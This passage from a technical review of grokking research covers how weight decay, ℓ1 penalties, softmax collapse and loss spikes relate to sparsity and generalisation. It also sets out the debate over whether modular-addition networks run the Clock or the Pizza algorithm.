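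Neurons keep changing direction after the network has fitted its data because weight decay keeps slightly undoing the fit, leaving a small error on the training points that produces a gradient. As the weights shrink, the error grows and the gradient turns the neurons more strongly towards a limited number of stable directions. Decay doesn't directly change a neuron's direction, since it shrinks all the neuron's weights in proportion. Xu and colleagues prove that neurons close enough to a stable direction converge to it exponentially fast, assuming among other things that their incoming and outgoing magnitudes are already equal and that each neuron's set of active training examples has stopped changing.

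A Gini coefficient of neuron sizes would largely miss this kind of simplification, because many copies of one neuron can be the same size. Grouping the neurons by direction before counting them would reveal it. The network may still not reach the simplest solution. In further experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks ended up with more directions than the target function required.

### Longer chains of weights

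The tie between one neuron and several copies comes from having exactly two weights, or sets of weights, in a row. Suppose a signal passes through three weights that no other signal uses. Their product is the chain's strength s, and for a given s the sum of their squares is smallest when each has magnitude s^(1/3). The penalty is then (3/2) × s^(2/3), and two chains of strength ½ cost 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times as much as one chain of strength 1. In general, a private chain of L weights costs (L/2) × s^(2/L):

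| Weights in the chain | Cost of one chain of strength 1 | Cost of two of strength ½ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.89 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

The penalty favours spreading the strength out when there is one weight, but putting it all in one place when there are three or more. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) proves a similar equivalence for networks made of parallel L-layer subnetworks, where weight decay becomes a sparsity penalty with exponent 2/L.

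For a chain of three or more weights, the weight decay penalty rises extremely steeply as the chain's strength increases from zero. A very weak chain therefore tends to stay weak, even if its benefit at full strength would outweigh the penalty. Which chains survive then depends on their starting weights as well as on how useful they are.

Varma and colleagues' theory applies the same arithmetic to whole circuits instead of chains. They assume that the circuits give identical scores on the training data and that the penalty on a circuit grows as its strength to the power 2/κ, where κ is roughly the number of layers. The best solution puts all the strength in the most efficient circuit if κ is 2 or more, and some in every circuit if κ is below 2. Their simulation used κ = 1.2, for which the best solution makes the memorising table an eighth as strong as the generalising table.

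The theorem doesn't fit well with the networks that ended at intermediate accuracy. Signals in a transformer pass through more than two layers of weights, so the theorem would predict a single solution, but Varma and colleagues found mixtures. One possible reason is that the theorem treats memorisation as a single unit with one strength, whereas a network could memorise only the training pairs that its generalising circuit answers least confidently.

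### Why a neuron would choose one frequency

A preference for few neurons still doesn't explain why a modular-addition neuron should be sparse in the Fourier basis. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* derives this sparsity, like its parity result, from maximizing the margin between right and wrong scores. Its theorem covers networks with one hidden layer that square their activations and train on the complete table. If such a network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the largest possible margin for its size, each neuron uses a single frequency, and all (p − 1)/2 frequencies appear in the network.

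The reason for the single frequency is another product of three magnitudes. Each neuron has one list of weights for the first input, one for the second and one for the answers. Its average contribution to the gap between right and wrong answers is, up to a constant, a sum over frequencies of

magnitude in list 1 × magnitude in list 2 × magnitude in list 3

when the phases match. The neuron's size limits the sum of the squares of all these magnitudes. With a limit of 1 and everything in one frequency, each magnitude is 0.577 and the product is 0.192. With two equal frequencies, each magnitude is 0.408 and the two products add up to only 0.136. Splitting the neuron between two frequencies loses 29% of its contribution.

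At the largest margin, all the wrong answers have equally low scores and only the correct answer scores higher. A single spike like this is a mixture of waves of every frequency, so the network as a whole needs all of them.

"Size" has an unusual definition in this theorem. One takes the norm of all the weights attached to each neuron, cubes it, and adds up the cubes (the cube root of the total is called the L2,3 norm). Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies both its output and its cubed norm by eight, so splitting the neuron into copies with the same combined output leaves the total unchanged. Ordinary weight decay is also neutral in this way for ReLU neurons, but with squaring neurons it would favour using fewer, as in the three-weight row of the table. The L2,3 norm removes that preference, which allows the solution to include every frequency. He and colleagues list the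 theorem among results that rely on non-standard losses.

The theorem also covers only the best possible weights in the limit of a vanishingly small penalty, not how training reaches them. Accuracy doesn't force the sparsity, since the paper constructs a network that fits the whole table with no sparsity in the Fourier basis, but with a smaller margin. In the paper's experiments, squaring networks trained with the special norm matched the prediction almost exactly. ReLU networks trained with an ordinary squared penalty came close, with about 90% of a typical neuron's squared magnitude in one frequency. The paper proves a similar result for combining permutations of up to five objects, where mathematical building blocks called irreducible representations take the place of frequencies.

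More recent theories follow the training process. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) also studies squaring networks on the complete table and finds that, from almost any starting weights, a neuron of fixed size that follows the gradient ends up with one frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* includes ordinary weight decay. In its simplified equations, each frequency in a neuron has a number that depends on the starting weights, and the frequency can take off only if this number is below a constant divided by the weight decay coefficient λ. The frequency with the lowest number takes off first and dominates. Stronger weight decay therefore lowers the limit for all frequencies equally, while the random starting weights determine which one dominates.

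These results may not hold for every ReLU neuron. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron trained on the complete table without weight decay need not settle on one frequency.

### Shared embeddings and AdamW

Real transformers don't satisfy the assumption that each chain has its own weights. The neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network share an embedding, so any number of them can use a frequency it contains without increasing the embedding's weight-decay penalty.

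A simple calculation suggests how this could produce a small set of key frequencies. Suppose a frequency has magnitude e in the embedding and the neurons that read it have a total strength of n, so its effect on the scores is e × n. The embedding adds ½e² to the weight decay penalty and the neurons add n. For an effect of 1, the penalty is smallest when e = n = 1, where it is 1.5. Two frequencies with an effect of ½ each have a total penalty of at least 1.89, again 1.26 times as much. Dividing n among more neurons doesn't change the penalty. Weight decay would therefore favour few frequencies with many neurons each, which is what Nanda and colleagues found, but it would not favour few frequencies in networks where every neuron has its own input weights. The calculation leaves out attention and the fact that extra frequencies separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly, so it can't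 predict how many frequencies a network will keep.

The derivation also fails for attention, for a different reason. Unlike with a ReLU neuron, doubling the weights that determine how much a head attends to each position doesn't simply double the output. It changes the share of attention each position gets, so rescaling these weights against a later layer would change the function.

The optimiser matters too. Varma and colleagues, He and colleagues and Swaroop all used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so that weights with small and large gradients move at similar speeds. It applies weight decay without this division. The derivation assumed that training follows the slope of the loss plus a sum of squares, which is not true of AdamW. In the extreme case of a perfectly steady gradient, the gradient update is the same size at every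 step however small the gradient is, and the weight settles at a magnitude of 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay setting, regardless of how much the weight matters.

This may be why Swaroop's incoming weights looked like square waves, with most values close to either +0.45 or −0.45. He leaves open whether ReLU, strong weight decay or both are responsible, and AdamW is another possible cause. A perfect square wave has about 81% of its squared magnitude in its main frequency, compared with roughly 90% in the ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty in their loss. Those networks differed from Swaroop's in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The preference for efficient circuits seems to hold with AdamW too, since Varma and colleagues derived their predictions for a penalty in the loss and confirmed them in networks trained with AdamW. They didn't test whether the absolute-value penalty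 on neurons also holds with AdamW.

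## When sparsity and generalisation come apart

Researchers have found networks that do well on new data while their weights are still spread out, and sparse networks that do badly. These exceptions are evidence that sparsity is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation, though some are more convincing than others. In some networks, becoming sparse and starting to generalise also happen thousands of epochs apart, so they can't simply be the same change.

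### A circuit that keeps shrinking

The shortest-path network that He, Jenne and colleagues trained generalised long before it reached its final sparsity. Its structure suits the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which stores for each point of a graph the shortest distance from the starting point found so far. At each step, the algorithm updates the distance of a point v from those of its neighbours u:

new distance of v = smallest value of (distance of u + length of the edge from u to v)

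If a point has one neighbour at distance 3, joined by an edge of length 4, and another at distance 5, joined by an edge of length 1, its new distance is 6, the smaller of 3 + 4 and 5 + 1. Each point also counts as its own neighbour, so it keeps its current distance if that is shorter. The network has two layers, enough for two steps of the algorithm. The researchers trained it on a few graphs of up to six points, with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, and tested it on 300 graphs of up to 200 points.

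The full network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 epochs, almost as soon as its training loss levelled off, so this wasn't grokking. But the working circuit that the researchers extracted kept shrinking, from 73 connections at epoch 1,000 to 31 at epoch 2,000 and 10 by epoch 3,000. The test loss of these circuits hardly changed, going from 0.0578 to 0.0565 to 0.0545. When the researchers ran the final 10 connections alone at earlier checkpoints, those connections didn't generalise until about epoch 3,000. Four more networks with different starting weights ended with circuits that did the same thing using different neurons.

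In Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, the generalising circuit formed first, and cleanup then removed what remained of the memorising solution. He, Jenne and colleagues find that the extra connections in their network were part of the working circuit, and conclude that training made an already generalising solution more compact.

The ℓ1 penalty favours merging duplicate paths even when merging them does not improve the network's answers. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in a row that no other signal uses. The path's strength is the product of the two weights, so the smallest ℓ1 penalty for a path of strength s is 2√s, when both weights have size √s. One path of strength 1 then has a penalty of 2, while two paths of strength ½ have a total penalty of 2.83. Ordinary weight decay penalises the two arrangements equally. The ℓ1 advantage of merging is larger for longer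 chains of weights.

This case shows that a network doesn't need its most compact circuit to generalise, but not that it can generalise with no concentration at all. Even the 73-connection circuit used only 0.4% of the network's 18,240 connections, so the network was already highly concentrated when it generalised. The case is also less decisive because the search might have missed a smaller circuit at epoch 1,000.

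The gap was much longer in another version of the experiment, in which points didn't count as their own neighbours. The network then had to compare a point's current distance, s, with the best distance through a neighbour, n. It learned to do so with a single ReLU:

min(n, s) = n − ReLU(n − s)

If n = 7 and s = 5, this gives 7 − 2 = 5. If n = 4 and s = 5, the ReLU gives zero and the result is 4. The full network again generalised early. At epoch 10,000 its circuit had 20 connections, close to the final 17, but those 17 didn't work on their own until about epoch 18,000. The connections that training removed had been computing part of this minimum.

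Sparsity measured over a whole network can also be a poor guide to how well it generalises on any one task. He, Jenne and colleagues trained another network on seven graph problems with a shared set of 99,712 connections. On graphs five times larger than the largest training graphs, its accuracy ranged from 36% on depth-first search to 98% on breadth-first search. These connections were the same for every task, so no single measure of their sparsity could explain that range.

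### A sparse circuit with a shortcut

A network trained by He, Jenne and colleagues learned both to find shortest distances and to report which points can be reached from the start. The standard method for the second task, reachability, is breadth-first search, which marks the starting point, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. The network received separate inputs and training answers for reachability and reached 100% test accuracy on it. The researchers found a circuit of 11 of the network's 18,432 connections that did both tasks, with 98.3% accuracy on reachability.

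The circuit was almost identical to the one for shortest distances, and its weights showed that the network wasn't doing a separate breadth-first search. It computed

reachability score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × d

where d is the network's internal version of the shortest distance. A positive score means "reachable". Every point except the start begins with a distance of 1,000, so a point that the search never reaches keeps a very large d and gets a negative score.

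The score changes sign at d = 9.04, so the shortcut should fail for a reachable point whose edges are long enough. This problem was visible in the weights but not in the test results, since the network answered every test case correctly. The circuit is small, easy to read and sufficient for nearly all the test answers, but it doesn't compute reachability in general.

### Grokking while the weights grow

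Nanda and colleagues' transformers didn't grok without weight decay, as we would expect if generalisation depended on weight decay shrinking the network. But *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces many such failures to rounding errors in calculating the loss.

The softmax function turns a network's scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. With two possible answers, if the right one scores g higher, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ). Most training software stores numbers in a 32-bit format, in which adding anything smaller than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once g is about 16, the computer rounds 1 + e⁻ᵍ to 1, so the loss and the gradient that would raise the right answer's score both become exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

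Networks that have memorised their training data tend to move gradually towards this point, because scaling up their weights still lowers the loss. Prieto and colleagues found that once training accuracy reached 100%, updates to the later layers pointed largely in the direction of the existing weights.

They tested the explanation on a network with two hidden layers and no weight decay, trained on addition modulo 113. Test accuracy stopped improving when softmax collapse began, which happened later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. With less training data, collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all. In another experiment, they removed the gradient for the right answers from epoch 6,000 onwards in a network that was generalising, and its test accuracy stopped improving too.

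To avoid the collapse, they replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x is zero or positive

s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x is negative

The replacement, StableMax, divides each s(x) by the sum of all the s(x) values. With scores of 15 and −15, ordinary softmax gives the wrong answer a probability of about 10⁻¹³, which is lost to rounding. StableMax gives it about 0.4%, which is large enough for the network to keep learning from. With this change, networks grokked on three standard tasks, including modular addition and sparse parity, without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. On modular addition, training with the ordinary loss on the same 40% of the table had left test accuracy at chance.

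The weight norms rose substantially during these runs, so grokking doesn't require them to fall. The weights still became sparse in the Fourier basis. Prieto and colleagues examined the output layer of a network that had grokked addition with StableMax and found it concentrated on a few frequencies, similar to what Nanda and colleagues had found. Prieto and colleagues call their own results "very superficial", and examining one layer can't establish how the network works. But the finding fits He, Wang and colleagues' equations for early training, which produce single-frequency neurons without weight decay. Weight decay may speed up or sharpen the concentration without being its only cause.

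Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay. Their optimiser takes the gradient g and subtracts the part that points along the current weights w:

adjusted gradient = g − (w · g / w · w) × w

If w = (3, 4) and g = (1, 0), the adjusted gradient is (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to w. Such a step can't simply scale up all the weights, so it mainly changes their relative sizes. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 generalised without first overfitting, and one version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. This happened without weight decay, so the long delay can't be a fixed time that weight decay needs to clean up a network's weights. The Fourier result comes from the StableMax runs, so it doesn't show how concentrated these fast-learning networks became.

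Softmax collapse may be another reason Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking with an ℓ1 penalty. Prieto and colleagues note that an ℓ1 penalty shrinks small and large weights by the same amount, while scaling up the network increases large weights the most, so the penalty may be too weak to prevent collapse. The shortest-path network trained successfully with an ℓ1 penalty, but it used squared error, which rises again if an output overshoots its target. This result fits Prieto and colleagues' account but is a weak test of it, because the task and the network were also different.

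Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute grokking to a change from "lazy" training, in which a network fits its data while its features barely change, to training that learns new features. According to Prieto and colleagues, Kumar's group saw this without regularisation in shallow networks trained with squared error. Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer didn't generalise in the same settings. The lazy-to-rich account doesn't require sparsity, because a network's neurons could all change what they respond to and still have equal magnitudes afterwards.

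Like Prakash and Martin, Golechha saw grokking without weight decay while the weight norm increased. The activation sparsity he measured levelled off before test accuracy rose, so in that case sparsity didn't simply follow accuracy either.

### Loss spikes and misleading weight growth

Some networks grok without weight decay, even with the ordinary softmax loss. This was surprising because, by one theoretical estimate, plain gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok in this setting. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) found that the training loss in these runs repeatedly spiked and recovered, and that the network generalised along the way. The norm of the last layer grew rapidly before each spike.

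Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, trace the spikes to the same rounding error. Their explanation has five steps:

1. For any training example, the gradients for all the possible answers should add up to zero. After softmax collapse, the right answer's gradient is rounded to zero, but the wrong answers still have tiny gradients.
2. The average of the output weights therefore drifts away from the average activation of the layer below.
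3. This drift changes the activations, which speeds up the drift, and both averages grow exponentially.
4. Eventually the right answer's lead shrinks on some examples, and its gradient suddenly returns.
5. The optimiser, Adam, scales its steps as AdamW does. Its estimate of the gradients' usual size has become tiny, so the next step is about 50 times larger than the one before, and the network's answers become almost random.

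Two interventions support this account. The spikes disappeared when the researchers either used 64-bit numbers for the loss calculation alone or forced the gradients to add up to zero. A network trained on division modulo 97 without weight decay gained test accuracy at each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps.

It is less clear why the spikes would help. Liu, Cao and colleagues suggest that the spikes push the network out of its current solution and let it find a better one. Prieto and colleagues suggest that they prevent complete softmax collapse. Thilak and colleagues found that increasing a small constant in Adam stopped both the spikes and grokking, but Prieto and colleagues found that too large a constant can by itself stop the network from learning. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether grokking stopped because the spikes were gone or because the constant was larger.

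The rapid growth in norm is weak evidence of how complicated the network's solution is. Adding the same number to a neuron's weight for every answer changes all the scores equally, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose one neuron's weights to four answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting 10 from each gives −10, −10, −10 and −9. The probabilities don't change, apart from rounding, but the Gini coefficient falls from 0.75 to 0.02. Judged by its raw weights, the network would seem to have lost almost all its sparsity. A researcher can easily remove the shared part, because it appears only in the constant term of the Fourier basis across answers.

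### Sparsity rises while accuracy falls

In Prakash and Martin's run on handwritten digits without weight decay, activation sparsity kept rising while test accuracy fell, so growing sparsity isn't enough for generalisation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 images, with starting weights eight times their usual size. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps, then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. In their abstract they call this a collapse to chance, but chance would be 10% for ten digits. They used squared error and 64-bit numbers, so softmax collapse can't be the explanation.

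Activation sparsity was similar at the best test accuracy and at the worst point of the collapse. Absolute weight entropy changed during the earlier phases, but no distinct feature marked the collapse. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy declined only slightly after its peak and then stayed high for a long time.

Prakash and Martin detected the collapse with a different measure. They randomly shuffle a layer's weights and calculate the eigenvalues of the resulting correlation matrix (roughly, how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns). Theory predicts how large these eigenvalues can be for ordinary random weights, and they call any eigenvalue far above that limit a correlation trap. They found no traps before or at the peak. After the collapse, the first hidden layer had an average of 7.5 and the second had one.

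Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their sizes, so a trap means that the sizes are unusual. Prakash and Martin prove that a single large enough weight can create a trap. In the collapsed network, one weight in the first layer had reached about −14.8, far outside the earlier range, while most weights were still near zero. This clear concentration of weight accompanied worse generalisation.

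Still, traps aren't a simple measure of how bad the collapse is. The network with weight decay also developed two in the first layer and one in the second, but lost little accuracy. Martin develops the software that counts traps, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

The collapsed network also looked clearer to a human eye. Prakash and Martin plotted the input pattern that the first layer amplified most. It was noise before grokking, a smooth ring at the peak and something like a figure 8 after the collapse. The incoming weights of some neurons also came to resemble digits, which Prakash and Martin interpret as memorised examples. So recognisable patterns in the weights may be signs of memorisation rather than of a general rule.

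### The same collapse in modular addition

Prakash and Martin then trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 for much longer than usual. They don't give its weight decay, so it's unclear whether decay should have prevented the collapse. This time, the Fourier measures changed along with accuracy. Three frequencies were the strongest at every stage, but their share of the total squared magnitude varied greatly:

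| Checkpoint | Test accuracy | Share in the embedding | Share in the output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 13% | 28% | 28% |
| After grokking | 100% | 89% | 99.7% |
| After the collapse | 60% | 12% | 14% |

An even spread over the 56 frequencies would give any three of them about 5%. Concentration and accuracy fell together in this run, whereas activation sparsity on handwritten digits kept rising. This is one reason to measure concentration in a basis that suits the task. But Fourier concentration alone doesn't determine accuracy, since the collapsed network was less concentrated than the network before grokking and still answered far more test pairs correctly.

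The collapsed network also seems to have kept some of the rule. Prakash and Martin grouped its scores for possible answers by their distance from the right answer, then averaged them over all input pairs. The right answer still had the highest average, and the strongest wave in these averages had about seven times the amplitude it had at the peak. A network that had forgotten how to add shouldn't favour the right sum, so the collapse doesn't seem to be the "catastrophic forgetting" they describe. Errors that vary from pair to pair may have outweighed a rule that was still present. But the average includes training pairs, which the network answered correctly throughout, so we can't tell from it how much of the rule carried over to new pairs.

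In Prakash and Martin's figures, the three frequencies together account for only about 14% of the squared magnitude of the attention keys, which help decide where the attention heads read from. That is too little to support their suggestion that the keys remained "tightly" aligned with those frequencies. The frequencies' strength in the average scores is better evidence that part of the rule survived.

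### Neurons fall silent in the Ising model

In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) studied grokking on a model from physics, a grid of spins that are each +1 or −1. The grid's energy is minus the sum of the products of neighbouring spins, so it is lowest when all the spins are the same. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 48 neurons to sort 8 × 8 grids into four energy ranges, using 4,000 examples, weight decay and starting weights seven times their usual size.

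The network fitted its training data early but got only about 55% of new grids right. Between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, its test accuracy rose to about 83%, many neurons became inactive and many weights approached zero. Later layers became sparser than earlier ones. The structure changed little after epoch 17,000.

Hutchison and Yevick measured sparsity as the share of weights with a magnitude below 0.01. This share would rise if all the weights shrank. But uniform shrinkage can't easily explain why the later layers were sparser, because the weight matrices between hidden layers were all the same size and started at the same scale.

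The study can't show that weight decay caused the sparsity. Sparsity stayed the same in the network used to illustrate training without decay, but the researchers had also returned that network's starting weights to their usual size, which alone suppresses grokking in their experiments. In a separate test with the large starting weights, removing decay kept test accuracy at about 55%, so decay mattered for generalisation in that setting. A fair comparison would measure sparsity with and without decay from the same large starting weights.

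They explain grokking by arguing that a dense network has many extra paths through which a slightly unfamiliar input can lead to a wrong answer. Removing neurons from the later layers closes these paths, and the network must be "sufficiently sparse" to classify new grids accurately. This explanation is plausible for the main run but hard to reconcile with their own dropout experiments.

In those experiments, Hutchison and Yevick used 144 neurons per hidden layer. A dropout rate of 4% was enough to speed up generalisation and suppress the delay. Above about 5%, training and test accuracy rose together, while the number of significant neurons stayed roughly constant. Hutchison and Yevick suggest that random removal prevents the network from relying on one stable small subnetwork. If so, a network can learn to generalise by depending less on any particular path, without removing most of them.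 They judged the number of significant neurons from an analysis like the one for the main run, so this doesn't prove that the network had no concentration at all. Nanda and colleagues' dropout networks provide similar evidence, since they did addition almost perfectly with only mildly concentrated embeddings.

### When concentration matters

Whether concentration helps seems to depend on what the components outside the concentrated part do. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the leftover frequencies added errors on unseen pairs, so removing them helped. In the shortest-path network, the extra connections were useful, and the network generalised while they were still there. A general measure such as the Gini coefficient doesn't distinguish harmful leftovers from useful extras, but researchers can do so by ablating them and checking the network's answers on new data.

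This also suggests that not all concentration is a by-product. Cleanup in modular addition does not look like one, but the late pruning of the shortest-path circuit does, because the penalty kept shrinking the circuit after test performance had levelled off.

| Case | What happened | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, He, Jenne and colleagues | The network generalised by epoch 1,000, but its final circuit worked alone only from about epoch 3,000 | That a network needs its most compact circuit to generalise |
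| Reachability, He, Jenne and colleagues | An 11-connection circuit used distance as a shortcut | That a small circuit and a perfect test score guarantee the expected algorithm |
| StableMax, Prieto and colleagues | Networks grokked without weight decay while their norms grew | That grokking requires weight decay or falling norms |
| Loss spikes, Liu, Cao and colleagues | Rounding errors inflated the weights, and test accuracy rose at each spike | That a growing norm means a network isn't learning to generalise |
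| Handwritten digits, Prakash and Martin | Activation sparsity kept rising as test accuracy fell | That rising activation sparsity is enough for generalisation |
| Long run on modular addition, Prakash and Martin | Fourier concentration fell below its level before grokking, but accuracy stayed well above its earlier level | That accuracy depends on Fourier concentration alone |
| Ising model with weight decay, Hutchison and Yevick | Neurons fell silent as test accuracy rose | No causal account, because the comparison without decay also changed the starting weights |
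| Ising model with dropout, Hutchison and Yevick | Test accuracy rose while the number of significant neurons stayed roughly constant | That the number of significant neurons must fall for a network to generalise |

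## Whether the recovered algorithm is the one the network runs

Researchers agree that networks trained on modular addition usually rely on waves of a few frequencies, but they disagree about how a network gets from the waves of a and b to the waves of a + b. A similar dispute arose when two groups trained the same kind of network on the same task, combining permutations, and described different algorithms.

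### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of evidence can support the claim that a network runs a particular algorithm:

- Sufficiency: the parts that the algorithm uses do the task on their own.
- Necessity: the network fails without those parts.
- Replacement: the network behaves the same when a formula from the algorithm takes the place of the parts that supposedly compute it.
- Prediction: the algorithm correctly implies how the network behaves on new inputs or after a change to its weights, including where it fails.

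Tests of sufficiency and necessity show where a computation happens but show little about what it is, which is why Nanda and colleagues couldn't identify the algorithm by ablating whole frequencies. Replacing parts of the network with a formula comes closer, but it can mislead when the formula works better than the parts it replaces. If the loss falls after a replacement, the edited network isn't doing quite what the original did, and the formula may have repaired a different algorithm.

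A wrong algorithm is less likely to pass a prediction test if its rivals predict something different. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a machine translation system that could be read as responding to gender directly or as using professions as a stand-in for gender. Both readings were reproducible, and only their different predictions for unfamiliar data could show which one to act on. In the shortest-path work, the weights of the reachability circuit implied a failure on long edges that no test had revealed. For modular addition, researchers can test every possible input, so the informative predictions are about what happens when they alter the network.

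### Two algorithms on the same circles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight. Both networks represented the numbers as points on circles. The researchers concluded that the network with ordinary attention ran Nanda and colleagues' algorithm and that the other ran a different one. They call the first algorithm the Clock and the second the Pizza.

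The Clock algorithm adds the angles of a and b, while the Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between their positions on the circle. On a clock face, 11 + 3 and 6 + 8 both give 2. The midpoint of 11 and 3 lies towards 1 o'clock, and that of 6 and 8 lies towards 7 o'clock. The midpoint of every pair that adds to 2 lies on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

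In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Its direction is half the angle of the sum, or the exact opposite direction if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives the angle of the sum in both cases, because an extra half turn becomes a full turn. The network can do this without multiplying two signals, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. For each frequency, the two algorithms give answer c these scores:

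Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the clock face, 4 + 10 gives 2 and 3 + 9 gives 12, but both midpoints are exactly at the centre, so one circle can't tell these sums apart. With an odd number such as 59, no pair is exactly opposite, but the nearly opposite ones are still hard. (He, Wang and colleagues' squaring neurons have a similar factor in a − b.)

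Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to separate the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how the score for an answer responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in that of b. If a network begins by adding the two embeddings, the same small change to either has the same effect. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. Distance irrelevance is the average variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the variation over all pairs. It is close to 0 if the score depends only on a − b, as in the Pizza algorithm.

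| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time and discarded the rest of the embedding. In the constant-attention network, accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. In the other network, which they interpret as running the Clock, accuracy didn't depend on a − b. This is strong evidence because it concerns where each network fails. However, after this edit the second network's score for the right answer varied with a + b, which the Clock doesn't predict. They suspect that the edit made the final step less accurate.

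On single circles of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, so the wrong algorithm can fit quite well. The two formulas share most of their structure, and their scores have a correlation of about 0.9 over all inputs and answers. Nanda and colleagues' 95% fit is better than 75%, but they had no rival formula to compare it with because nobody had yet described the Pizza.

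One of their replacement tests has the same weakness. They kept only the parts of the neurons' formulas proportional to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and the loss fell. In a Pizza, those waves are multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Keeping only the pure waves would replace that factor with its average, about 0.64, which would turn the Pizza into a Clock and probably lower its loss too.

### What decides between Clock and Pizza

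Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between the two extremes, using

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

Low values of α produced mostly Pizzas and high values mostly Clocks. The switch was sharp, and it came at a higher α in wider networks. The researchers' explanation is that attention can multiply signals, which the Clock needs, while extra width mainly strengthens the ordinary layers, which suit the Pizza. Some networks seemed to be hybrids that used some circles for the Clock and others for the Pizza. A small change in architecture can therefore change the algorithm without making the embedding less sparse.

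This comparison covers only networks with circular embeddings. Among the transformers that learned the task, 34% of those with one layer met Zhong and colleagues' criterion for a circle, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The criterion is strict and may reject networks in which circles of similar size overlap, but the researchers also found embeddings shaped like lines and three-dimensional curves, whose algorithms they left for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle "a robust empirical regularity" and cites Zhong and colleagues' paper as evidence, but omits their results that count against this claim.

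### Are they really different algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. In both kinds of network, they find, the signal that a typical first-layer neuron receives just before ReLU is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

This is one wave in a plus one wave in b, with the same frequency and with phases φ and ψ.

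McCracken and colleagues compare the whole network to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use this way, but a neuron can still narrow down the answer approximately. At frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours on the circle, because 17 × 7 is one more than 2 × 59. A neuron might therefore respond to answers such as 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14. They call such a group an approximate coset. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the right answer is the one that fits all the groups.

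Their theory also predicts how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network uses m randomly chosen frequencies with equal weight. The right answer then beats every wrong answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies give at least an even chance of such a lead. This is close to the three to five that Nanda and colleagues usually found. Across many values of n, the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of n, as expected from the formula.

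McCracken and colleagues also found that a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding uses about n/2 frequencies, while adding either a trainable embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful. They don't know why. The result supports the idea that a shared embedding helps produce a small set of key frequencies, but it can't be the only cause, because an extra layer has the same effect without one.

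Their best evidence is that in most of the settings they tried, including Clocks and Pizzas, they could replace the first-layer neurons' inputs with fitted waves of this simple form without lowering accuracy. In the later layers of transformers, they also needed waves in a + b. Still, they unify the two circuits partly by describing the algorithm less precisely. The template "use several frequencies, each of which narrows down the answer" fits both the Clock and the Pizza because it leaves open how the network combines a and b, which is where Zhong and colleagues saw the difference. McCracken and colleagues accept this, and compare the two circuits to programs that implement the same search method with different data structures.

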